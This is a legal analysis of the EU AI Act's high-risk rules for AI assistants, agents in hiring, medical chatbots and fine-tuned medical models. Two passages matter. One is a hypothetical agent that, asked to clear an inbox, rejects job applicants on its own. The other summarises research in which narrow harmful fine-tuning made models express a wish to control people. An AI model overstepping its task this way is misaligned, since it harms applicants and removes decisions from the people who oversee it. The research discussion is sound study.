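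Schnurr mainly worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. He gives the example of a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Education is also on the Annex III list, but it would be strange if every such university had to carry out a conformity assessment.

If nobody is the provider, two employers could produce the same comparison of the same candidates, one with a dedicated recruitment product and the other with a general assistant, and only the first would have to tell the applicants. Employers would have fewer duties when they used the cheaper, less tested tool. This seems acceptable when the assistant shortens a six-page CV, but much less so once recruiters rely on its comparisons to decide whom to interview.

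Schnurr wants official guidance on this situation, in which a system gradually comes to support a high-risk purpose through the everyday actions of staff. The European Commission says in a footnote to its draft that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when a company becomes a provider. It does not seem to have published them as of early December 2026. For now, the most relevant official text is paragraph 12 of the classification draft, which concerns the maker.

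### What paragraph 12 says

Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have several purposes, including general-purpose ones. The European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes or agrees with customers: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable, and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

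Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of a maker's materials. If the terms prohibit using the assistant for employment decisions, but the maker's website shows a recruiter using it to choose between finalists, the prohibition fails because the maker is promoting the use it claims to exclude.

If the sales pages, help articles and sample prompts all exclude hiring, the exclusion should hold. A harder case, and probably the most common one, is a maker that advertises its assistant "for every team", never mentions recruitment in its marketing, and excludes it in a single clause of the terms. The marketing doesn't promote hiring, but one clause is hardly a consistent limit across all materials. The draft has no worked example that settles this.

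Paragraph 12 also affects the employer, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that has not been classified as high-risk. If the assistant was already high-risk when the maker released it, the employer does not make it high-risk by using it for hiring. The maker is the provider, and the employer whose recruiters compare candidates is only a deployer. A broad reading of paragraph 12 therefore takes responsibility away from the companies that decide to use assistants for hiring.

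Lawyers don't fully agree on how strict paragraph 12 is. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper takes the view that whoever directs the use of a multi-purpose system defines its purpose, and thinks the draft largely confirms this. But it also finds that the paragraph effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed assistants, which "may set a high bar" for their makers. Another firm, Freshfields, writes more cautiously in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that the intended purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. The Commission's wording is "will be deemed", so DLA Piper's reading is closer to the text.

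### The objection from the software industry

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, objects in its response to the *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. If an assistant were high-risk whenever it could compare CVs and a recruiter could be expected to ask it to, nearly every assistant would be high-risk.

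BSA developed the argument in September, in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). BSA says the Commission has turned a test of intended purpose into a test of capability, and wants it to remove the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

BSA has a good point about that sentence. A use can't count as intended just because it is foreseeable, since the Act keeps "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separate from the intended purpose. The European Commission also rejects a capability test elsewhere in the same draft, where a footnote on procurement says that a system for evaluating tender offers is not high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed bidder. The same reasoning seems to protect a general assistant.

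However, BSA overstates what the Commission is asking for. BSA says a system would be high-risk unless its provider "consistently prevents every such use", which no provider could technically do. Paragraph 12 is about how the provider describes and limits the system in materials it controls, such as its website. It doesn't require the assistant to be incapable of reading a CV.

Schnurr says a restriction might need technical safeguards and asks for guidance on how strong they would have to be. Such safeguards would be difficult to build for hiring, because an applicant who wants help with a CV and a recruiter who wants it assessed may upload the same two documents. A batch of forty CVs is easier to recognise, but a filter that catches only large batches would miss most of what the HR staff in Schnurr's example are doing.

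### Why a disclaimer can't be enough

The opposite worry is that makers could use their terms of service to avoid the law. If a disclaimer always worked, a maker could advertise to recruiters, collect their subscriptions and prohibit recruitment in a clause that few of them read. The maker would then no longer be the provider for hiring, and it could also lose its duty to help the employer. The employer would be left with an assistant that nobody had tested for hiring, even though its maker had encouraged that use.

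BSA's alternative doesn't deal with this. BSA proposes in its consultation response that a general-purpose system stay out of the high-risk class if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost every general assistant meets that description, including one that the provider's sales team demonstrates to HR departments. BSA also wants any high-risk use by a customer to count as a change of purpose under Article 25(1)(c), which would make the customer responsible every time. That would give a clear answer in Schnurr's example, but it would also turn large numbers of ordinary employers into providers, which he warns against.

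Deleting the sentence on foreseeable uses and keeping the rule on contradictory marketing would probably be a better solution. A maker would then be responsible for its product's use in hiring if it promoted that use, but not merely because the product is versatile. BSA's request for examples of adequate contract terms is also reasonable, since the Commission currently sets a standard without showing what meets it.

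As the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that other business groups also feared the draft would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, also found parts of the draft unclear and warned that several of its examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

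### What the makers' own policies allow

The large developers' usage policies show that the Commission's standard could be hard to meet. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment and medicine. They also prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

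Anthropic's September 2025 policy listed CV screening, hiring tools and medical guidance among its high-risk uses. A qualified professional had to review the output before anyone acted on it, and the customer had to disclose that it was using AI. These conditions applied only to consumer-facing uses, so it is doubtful whether they covered a recruiter's internal comparison of candidates. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited automated decisions that materially harm individual rights unless a human supervised them, and gave employment and healthcare as examples. Developers revise these policies often, so an employer should check the version that applies to its contract.

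All of these versions allowed AI in hiring under conditions, mainly that a person stays involved. That may be sensible advice for users, but it does little to help the maker under paragraph 12, where the test is whether the maker excludes high-risk uses. A policy that explains how to use an assistant responsibly for hiring comes close to confirming that hiring is an intended use. Human review doesn't help either, because the Commission doesn't treat it as changing a system's class.

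DLA Piper observes that many general-purpose providers explicitly mention HR and recruitment when promoting their products, along with legal research and public-sector decisions. It concludes that providers that market their products this way may not be able to avoid the high-risk class by adding an exception to their terms.

The draft therefore gives makers an incentive to ban hiring uses outright instead of setting conditions, and to remove mentions of recruiters from their websites. This would make their position clearer but would not necessarily protect applicants. Some HR staff would still use the assistant for hiring, and their employer could lose its claim to the maker's help. A maker that allows hiring uses under conditions has not clearly prohibited high-risk use, so it would still owe that help if the employer became the provider.

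### When several components count as one system

Assistants increasingly work as agents, which plan a task, use other software and pass work to one another. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission assesses such combinations as one system, as it does a CV ranker split into modules. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision.

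The Commission normally exempts interview scheduling, for example. An agent that offers appointments to ten people a recruiter has chosen remains a separate, logistical tool. But if it offers them to the ten applicants another agent has rated highest, the two agents together determine who gets an interview. The employer then can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that one agent only writes summaries and the other only manages a calendar.

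BSA objects that a company that develops a harmless component could take on high-risk duties because a customer built it into a hiring tool. But paragraph 75 says only that the combination is one system, not that every supplier becomes its provider. The provider would normally be whoever built the combined system, and the Commission could remove the doubt by saying so. BSA is more convincing when it objects that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" are vague, since a company would have to apply these terms to every tool connected to its HR software.

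The rule also leaves out an important medical case. Schnurr describes a hospital that connects four systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score feeds into a second, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which sets alarm thresholds on the ward. The third system's output feeds into a fourth, which helps to allocate beds. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on more recent patients, following a plan it declared in advance, and accuracy improves for elderly people.

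That update is probably not a substantial modification. But the same patient may now get a different score, and the ward system was validated on the old scores. It gives low-risk patients looser alarm thresholds, so a shift in the scores could delay an alarm even though nobody has changed the ward system. Paragraph 75 doesn't clearly help, because it belongs to the rules for Annex III uses, and systems like these would mostly be high-risk as medical devices. It also doesn't specify which vendor should have noticed the problem, or whether the hospital should have. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles set out in the Act.

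### An agent that takes on hiring by itself

The least settled case is an agent that starts a high-risk task nobody gave it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear a shared inbox. The agent finds eighty job applications, decides most are weak, sends rejections and forwards six to the manager. It has selected applicants, which the manager did not intend.

Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such systems, because their effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to deploy them for it. Paragraph 75 doesn't cover this case, because the Commission extends it to agents only where their linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, and here there was none.

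Paragraph 12 might make the maker responsible if it sold the agent as able to handle any office work and never excluded recruitment. This case is the strongest argument for the disputed sentence on foreseeable uses. It seems fair to hold a person responsible first when they have to choose to misuse a chat assistant, but when an agent chooses its own steps, its maker can predict and limit them better than the customer can. However, the employer gave the agent access to the inbox and could have withheld it.

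Schnurr asks the Commission to decide how the provider of an agent and the organisation running it should share responsibility. The planned guidelines on Article 25 are the obvious place to do so. Until then, an employer can avoid most of the problem by keeping general-purpose agents out of recruitment inboxes and applicant databases.

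## A chatbot that gives medical advice

Annex III lists recruitment but not medical advice. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the list exhaustive, and only a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, can change it. A chatbot that tells users what might be causing a rash is therefore not high-risk under Annex III, even if its advice is bad.

A chatbot that gives medical advice can still become high-risk through Article 6(1), which covers regulated products. The relevant law is Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The chatbot's maker has to determine whether the software has a medical purpose, what its risk class is, and whether that class requires assessment by a notified body. If it does, the chatbot is both a medical device and a high-risk AI system.

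### From medical purpose to high-risk status

Software is a medical device under Article 2(1) of the MDR if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The manufacturer's instructions and sales material are evidence of that intention, as they are under the AI Act. Recital 19 excludes software for general purposes, even when a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

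Two Court of Justice judgments on the older device directive help to determine whether a chatbot is a medical device. In *Brain Products* (2012), the court held that equipment for recording brain activity is not a medical device if the manufacturer doesn't intend it for a medical purpose. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it doesn't act on the body. The provider of a general assistant can rely on *Brain Products*, but a chatbot sold to check people's medicines for interactions closely resembles the software in *Snitem*.

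Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the national authorities, adds that software isn't a device if it only stores, transmits or looks up data. A chatbot that explains what atrial fibrillation is works much like an encyclopedia, but one designed to write an assessment of a person's symptoms does more than look up data.

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 in its Annex VIII classifies software. If the software provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it belongs to class IIa, with two exceptions:

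- it belongs to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention;
- it belongs to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

Software that monitors physiological processes is also at least class IIa, and all other medical software is class I.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put almost any broad diagnostic tool in class III, because some wrong diagnoses kill people. The MDCG guidance is less severe. It uses a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from around the world, which combines the patient's condition with how much the software contributes to the decision:

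| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software guides the next steps | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

No cell in the grid contains class I. Software that merely informs a decision about a minor complaint is still class IIa.

The manufacturer of a class I device normally declares the product compliant itself. For class IIa and above, a notified body must examine the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence, before the device goes on sale. This is the third-party assessment that Article 6(1) of the AI Act requires.

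The European Commission confirms in its draft that Article 6(1) can cover remote services and consumer products, so running on a remote server or being sold directly to patients doesn't exempt a chatbot. The Commission also says that the AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law and doesn't change them. "High-risk" therefore includes class IIa devices, which are only one step above the lowest class in device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices are automatically high-risk, and that only a narrow group of self-certified products may fall outside the category.

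### Four products built on one model

Four companies could license the same language model and reach different results:

| Product | Medical purpose | Likely device class | AI Act status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness coach | No | Not a device | Not high-risk |
| Symptom checker | Yes | IIa or higher | High-risk |
| Diagnostic adviser for doctors | Yes | IIa to III | High-risk |
| Note-taking tool | Usually not | Not a device, or class I | Usually not high-risk |

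The *wellness coach* suggests bedtimes, recipes and walks. It remains lifestyle software as long as its maker markets it that way, and a user who mentions chest pain doesn't give it a medical purpose. But if the maker claims on its website that the software treats insomnia or helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, it becomes a medical device. A wrong insulin dose can kill, so advice on insulin could easily put the software in class IIb or III.

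A coach can also become high-risk as a component of someone else's device, for example inside the app for a glucose monitor. For such components, the European Commission counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions and includes serious psychological harm among the harms to health. The danger must be more than theoretical. A coach that only recommends recipes would probably not pose such a danger, but one that tells a user to ignore a low glucose alarm would.

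A symptom checker asks about a person's symptoms, suggests possible causes and recommends whether to see a doctor. Its output informs decisions about diagnosis, so the product is at least class IIa. Calling the output "educational" does little to change that classification if the product is meant to assess individual users.

Many older symptom checkers were in class I under the previous directive. Under the MDR's transitional rules, they can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer applied to a notified body in time and doesn't significantly change their design or purpose. Replacing a fixed questionnaire with a language model would almost certainly be a significant change, so the manufacturer would need an MDR certificate first.

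The *diagnostic adviser* reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses to a doctor. As with hiring tools, the product is still high-risk even though a human makes the final decision, because Rule 11 covers information that people use to make decisions. The doctor's role can still affect the device class, since the MDCG grid is less strict about guiding a decision than about making a diagnosis. The manufacturer can also lower the class by limiting the tool to less serious conditions, if its instructions and marketing keep to that limit.

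The *note-taking tool* records a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's file. If it only documents what the doctor and patient said, there is a good argument that its purpose is administrative. But in England, where EU device law doesn't apply, NHS England says in its 2025 guidance that software using generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device. Even if an EU authority took the same view, a class I note-taker would not be high-risk under Article 6(1), because no notified body has to assess it.

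The obvious next features for a note-taking tool are a list of diagnoses the doctor may have missed and a draft treatment plan. Either would put the tool in the same position as the diagnostic adviser. A vendor that wants to keep its tool out of the high-risk class has to control the model's output as well as the sales team's promises, because a model asked for a summary may add a likely diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

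### Prof. Valmed and ChatGPT Health

Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool from the German company Validated Medical Information, received a CE mark as a class IIb medical device in 2025, which allows the company to sell it throughout the EU. The company presents it as decision support for healthcare professionals, who can ask about diagnosis and treatment and receive answers drawn from a library of vetted medical sources.

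Prof. Valmed is a class IIb device, which a notified body must assess, so it meets the conditions of Article 6(1). Because it is already on the market, it could fall under the exemption for existing systems, but replacing its language model might end that exemption.

OpenAI chose a very different purpose for ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where consumers can connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI said the service was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Its suggested uses included understanding test results, preparing for appointments and planning diet and exercise. At launch, OpenAI did not offer the service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

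If OpenAI offered the same service in the EU, its statement about diagnosis and treatment would be relevant but might not settle the question. Planning exercise is a lifestyle use, and explaining what a cholesterol test measures is general information. But a service that reads someone's own results alongside their medical history and explains what might be wrong is hard to distinguish from a symptom checker with better data. An authority would have to decide whether OpenAI's examples promote that use despite the statement.

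The argument for falling outside the medical device rules is stronger for the ordinary ChatGPT, because it is general-purpose software. Europeans can ask it about a lump or a drug dose without making it a medical device. The slightly perverse result is that a tool for trained professionals, with vetted sources and a notified body's certificate, is high-risk, while a general assistant that answers the same question for a worried patient may not be.

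### Emergency triage under Annex III

Medical software can also become high-risk without being a medical device. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them, and it mentions emergency patient triage.

The European Commission splits point 5(d) into five types of system. Two of them concern the "dispatching" of triage systems, which is awkward wording because triage systems aren't dispatched to patients. The Commission's examples are clearer. They include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, which is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis, and chatbots that trigger emergency medical services in medical institutions.

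The Commission's most relevant example is a mental health crisis triage chatbot. People contact an emergency mental health service by chat, and the system analyses their language to assess how severe and urgent each case is. The Commission specifies that the chatbot does not clinically assess or diagnose anyone. It is still high-risk because it directs the response, could misclassify someone and acts as a first emergency triage.

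A chatbot probably can't judge the severity of a mental health crisis without making something like a clinical assessment. If it estimates a person's risk of suicide so that staff can choose an intervention, its maker may have built a medical device. The Commission handles the overlap by applying Article 6(1) where its conditions are met and point 5(d) otherwise. A class I triage device would therefore still be high-risk under point 5(d).

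The choice of route still matters to the maker. If the crisis chatbot is a medical device of class IIa or above, a notified body must assess it. If it is a non-device under point 5(d), it needs only the provider's own conformity assessment, although the AI Act's duties would start eight months earlier. A maker can therefore avoid outside examination by describing the chatbot's assessments as non-clinical, even though they determine which suicidal person gets help first. A notified body's certificate seems most valuable for this kind of product.

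The example for point 5(d) concerns contacts with an emergency service, and the Commission suggests using national law to decide which services count. A companion chatbot that notices suicidal messages and shows a helpline number is probably outside the point, because it doesn't rank cases for an emergency service or send anyone. A symptom checker that tells a user at home to call an ambulance is a less clear case. It sorts urgent cases from others, but the emergency service still makes its own assessment when the user calls.

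The Commission gives a similar example to the medical note-taker. A system that transcribes poor-quality emergency calls and identifies keywords is outside point 5(d), because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. But an assistant is high-risk if it listens for keywords that might indicate a medical emergency and helps the call-taker judge severity. A system that highlights the words "can't breathe" in red could fit either description. A provider that wants its system to stay outside point 5(d) should probably avoid colours, scores and alerts that show the call-taker which words matter most.

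Scheduling ordinary medical appointments and estimating recovery times to manage hospital beds are outside the list. Software that shows rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties is on the list but exempt under Article 6(3), as long as it only organises facts and doesn't rank the casualties. The crisis chatbot is unlikely to get that exemption because it uses what a person writes to evaluate their mental state, which is very probably profiling.

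### Whether device law should be enough

Most medical chatbots in the high-risk class have to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. During negotiations on the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament tried to change this by moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. According to the trade publication Medical Device Network, Parliament agreed to the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026.

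The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, the European Commission explains that only Article 6(1) and a few provisions on amending product laws and reviewing the Act apply. A diagnostic chatbot in Section B would therefore still be classified as high-risk, but without the AI Act duties that normally follow. Equivalent duties would apply only if legislators or the Commission put them into device law.

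Manufacturers wanted the move. Their association, MedTech Europe, argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the maker of AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life. It said a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients. It made the same argument about glucose monitors, where it considers the AI's risk inseparable from the device's.

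The AI Act duplicates some of device law, but less than this example implies. It lets manufacturers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems, and it uses the conformity assessment in device law. The maker of the cancer software would therefore go through a single assessment with more requirements. The extra documents and expertise still cost money, and the European Commission estimates that around 90% of medical technology companies are small or medium-sized.

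Three academics argued the opposite in *Medical AI at Risk*, which Health Action International, an organisation that campaigns on access to medicines, published two days before the vote. They argued that doctors already use medical AI, whereas replacement rules in device law would depend on later legal acts with no guaranteed date or content. They added that spreading AI rules over several product laws would fragment them and create uncertainty, which could itself slow the adoption of medical AI.

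They also argued that device law focuses on safety and performance and doesn't fully address biased training data, opaque systems or unequal results for different groups of patients. A symptom checker might perform well on average but miss heart attacks in women more often than in men. A good clinical evaluation should look for this, but the AI Act sets explicit requirements for the data and for examining bias.

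Their most convincing argument concerns hospitals. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, while the AI Act also gives deployers monitoring and oversight duties. A hospital could buy a well-tested diagnostic chatbot and then give it to staff who don't know when to distrust it. Better documentation from the manufacturer would not solve that problem. MedTech Europe's two examples both concern product assessment, so they don't address this problem.

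The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept medical devices in Section A. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, prevailed over Parliament. The association complained that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained German pressure while medical devices had not. The deal also postponed the duties for devices by a year, so it did not provide the immediate protection the academics had asked for either.

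The final law addresses duplication by letting the Commission limit AI Act requirements that overlap with device law, though Taylor Wessing points out that manufacturers must comply with both sets of rules until the Commission uses this power. Using it could remove some of the duplication while keeping hospitals' duties, which have no real equivalent in device law. In principle, this is better than a wholesale move to Section B, though it depends on how carefully the Commission compares the two laws.

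### The proposed revision of device law

The dispute didn't end in May, because the Commission had already proposed the same move in a different law. On 16 December 2025 it published a proposal to revise the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices* that the proposal would move both regulations to Section B. Chapter III of the AI Act, which contains the high-risk requirements, would then no longer apply directly to medical devices.

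The Commission would then have to write AI requirements into device law through implementing acts. It would have to take Chapter III into account but would not have to copy it, which leaves a lot of room to decide what a diagnostic chatbot must do. Manufacturers would need only the conformity assessment in device law. Chapter III also contains deployers' duties, so hospitals would lose those duties for medical devices unless the new rules restored them.

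The proposal would also change Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid higher classes where the effect on patients is limited. The Commission wants to align the rule with the IMDRF's risk categories, but Al Khayat acknowledged that turning a matrix into legal wording is very complicated.

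A change to device law that looks like a technical correction could move some chatbots from class IIa to class I. A symptom checker limited to colds and hay fever is a plausible candidate, since it informs decisions about conditions that are rarely serious. In class I, it would no longer need a notified body, so it would also leave the AI Act's high-risk class under Article 6(1), even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

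This may be reasonable for hay fever, but the software has to recognise when a cough has a more serious cause than a cold. Users can also describe crushing chest pain to a language model whose instructions limit it to minor complaints. The new rule would need to state whether the class depends only on the conditions the manufacturer names or also on the dangerous ones users are likely to describe.

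Both legislators have moved towards the revision. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. After the vote, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in the result, but its concern about AI is much the same as the academics'.

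The Council followed on 8 December 2026. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports a "political agreement" on a compromise from the Irish Presidency, but this is among the member states, not a final deal with Parliament. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* calls it a general approach, the usual term for the Council's negotiating position. The association welcomed some progress but again criticised weaker AI safety requirements. It would prefer to offer lighter and cheaper assessments to manufacturers with a proven record of quality.

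Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so manufacturers are preparing for AI Act duties in August 2028 that may no longer apply directly to them by then. For now, the existing Rule 11 still applies, and even a symptom checker for hay fever needs to be assessed by a notified body.

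## A medical model made by fine-tuning an existing one

Many medical software companies *fine-tune* an existing language model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, specialised set of data. A popular starting point is MedGemma, Google's collection of open models for medical text and images, built on its general-purpose Gemma 3 models. The versions have 4 billion or 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

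Suppose a company fine-tunes MedGemma on clinical records and sells the result to hospitals as software that suggests diagnoses. It could be the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a high-risk AI system, or both. Whether it counts as a model provider depends on how much computing it used for the fine-tuning, and whether the system is high-risk depends on what the product is for.

### The one-third test

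The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

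For a typical language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the word fragments the model reads. Take a model with 7 billion parameters that its developer trained on 2 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes all of it on 100 million tokens of clinical records:

- original training: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations;
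- fine-tuning: 6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The fine-tuning took 0.005% of the computing used to train the original model. To reach the threshold of 2.8 × 10²² operations, the company would have to fine-tune on about 667 billion tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per hospital letter, that is about 667 million letters, more than one for every person in the EU.

A company that doesn't know how many operations it took to train the original model, and can't estimate the number, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A company above the threshold would only have to document its own changes, summarise its own training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission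 and manage that risk.

The original model in this example may not count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training used more than 10²³ operations. MedGemma's smaller version is close to this threshold. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 gives 4 trillion training tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model, which works out at 9.6 × 10²² operations before any medical training. The 27-billion-parameter model, with 14 trillion tokens, is far above the threshold at about 2.3 × 10²⁴.

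CERRE (2025) has warned that computing power may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, smaller specialised models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) improve. The Commission's counting method makes this worse because it leaves out the computing that went into the model being copied. However, the duties here mainly concern documentation and copyright, while the company's medical safety duties come from the other test.

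### Why the amount of computing doesn't matter for the system

The diagnostic software is high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, and that follows from its medical purpose. The company would be its provider after fine-tuning on one record, on a million or on none. The two tests can therefore give any combination of answers:

| What the company does | Provider of a general-purpose model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
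|---|---|---|
| Sells diagnostic software with MedGemma unchanged | No | Yes |
| Fine-tunes with 0.005% of the original computing and sells diagnostic software | No | Yes |
| Retrains above the one-third threshold and publishes a general research model | Yes | No |
| Retrains above the threshold and sells both the model and diagnostic software | Yes | Yes |

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which cover MedGemma, place the medical duties on customers. Anyone who distributes a modified version must seek authorisation from the health regulator where applicable. The terms also prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably concludes that this could happen, it can end the agreement, and the customer must then delete both the original model and its fine-tuned version. A company whose certified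 product depends on MedGemma would then have to replace the model, which could require a new assessment.

The company might try to avoid the provider's duties by selling only the fine-tuned weights and letting each hospital build its own software around them. A model isn't a system, so the hospital would then normally be the system's provider. The company's fine-tuning is well below the one-third threshold, so it would not be a model provider either, and nobody would have to document the medical fine-tuning under Article 53. The hospital could still demand information under Article 25(4) (discussed below). If the company advertised the weights for diagnosis, a device authority might well treat them as a medical device.

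### What a small amount of fine-tuning can change

The 0.005% figure is a poor predictor of how differently the model will behave. Two studies from 2025, one of medical accuracy and one of behaviour on subjects outside medicine, found large changes after fine-tuning that would fall far below the Commission's threshold.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models on clinical tasks* (Dorfner et al., 2025) compared models fine-tuned on biomedical data with general-purpose ones, using case challenges from two medical journals and a range of clinical text tasks. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B answered 30% correctly, compared with 64.3% for the general Llama 3 model of the same size. The larger versions of these models scored about the same on cases from *JAMA*, at 66.4% and 65% respectively. The medical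 models tended to do worse on tasks that didn't test medical knowledge directly, and they invented information more often.

Part of the gap between the small models may come from differences in their general instruction training, not from the medical data. The models are also old, and a company starting from MedGemma could do much better. But the developers were trying to improve these models for medicine, and a buyer who went only by the word "medical" in the name would have chosen the worse small model.

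The other study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), used deliberately harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models, including Gemma 3 models, on narrow sets of bad advice, each on one subject, such as medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. In the worst cases, about 40% of the answers were *misaligned*, for example encouraging harm or expressing a wish to control people, though nearly all the answers were still coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

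Clinical records are not written to harm patients, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of training on a normal hospital dataset. But records contain mistakes and outdated treatments, and no company can read 100 million tokens to find them all. A test of diagnostic accuracy could also miss the kind of change Turner and colleagues found, because it covers only diagnosis.

Google's test results for MedGemma therefore apply to the original model rather than the fine-tuned version the company sells. They can help the company choose a model to fine-tune and decide what to test, but it has to repeat the relevant safety and accuracy tests on its own version, including tests on subjects it didn't fine-tune for. For example, it has to test how the software responds when a doctor asking about a rash mentions that the patient has suicidal thoughts.

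### What the original developer owes the company

To plan those tests, the company needs to know what MedGemma was trained on, where it fails and which tests Google has already run. Three rules could require Google to provide this information, but each has gaps.

Article 53 would entitle the company to information on MedGemma's capabilities and limits, unless the exemption for free and open-source models applies. MedGemma's licence probably doesn't qualify, although the model is often called open. The European Commission's guidelines require a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model with few conditions, such as crediting the developer. They also allow proportionate safety restrictions. Google's list of prohibited uses might pass as a safety restriction, but the clause on medical device manufacturers protects Google rather than patients. Google can also restrict use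 remotely if it believes someone has broken the terms.

If the exemption doesn't apply, Google must give the company this documentation, at least for the versions that count as general-purpose. It may not have to do so yet, because it released the first MedGemma models before 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gives providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply.

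Article 25(2) requires a system's first provider to help a company that takes over as provider. It probably doesn't apply to Google, which supplied a model and not a system. But the company that fine-tuned Google's model would owe a hospital this help if the hospital retrained the diagnostic software so extensively that the hospital became the provider. A first provider can usually avoid the duty by clearly stating that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one, but such a statement makes little sense for diagnostic software that was high-risk from the start.

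The most useful rule for the company is *Article 25(4)*, which requires a written agreement with suppliers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added "AI model" to the list of things suppliers provide, which removed any doubt that models are covered. The exemption for open-source suppliers doesn't extend to general-purpose models, so Google would need an agreement with the company even if MedGemma's licence were fully open.

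Google could argue that its terms of use, which are in writing, already are that agreement, but they don't serve its purpose, which is to specify the information and assistance the company needs to comply. Under the terms, Google provides the model "as is" and promises no documentation or technical help. The terms also state that they contain everything the parties have agreed.

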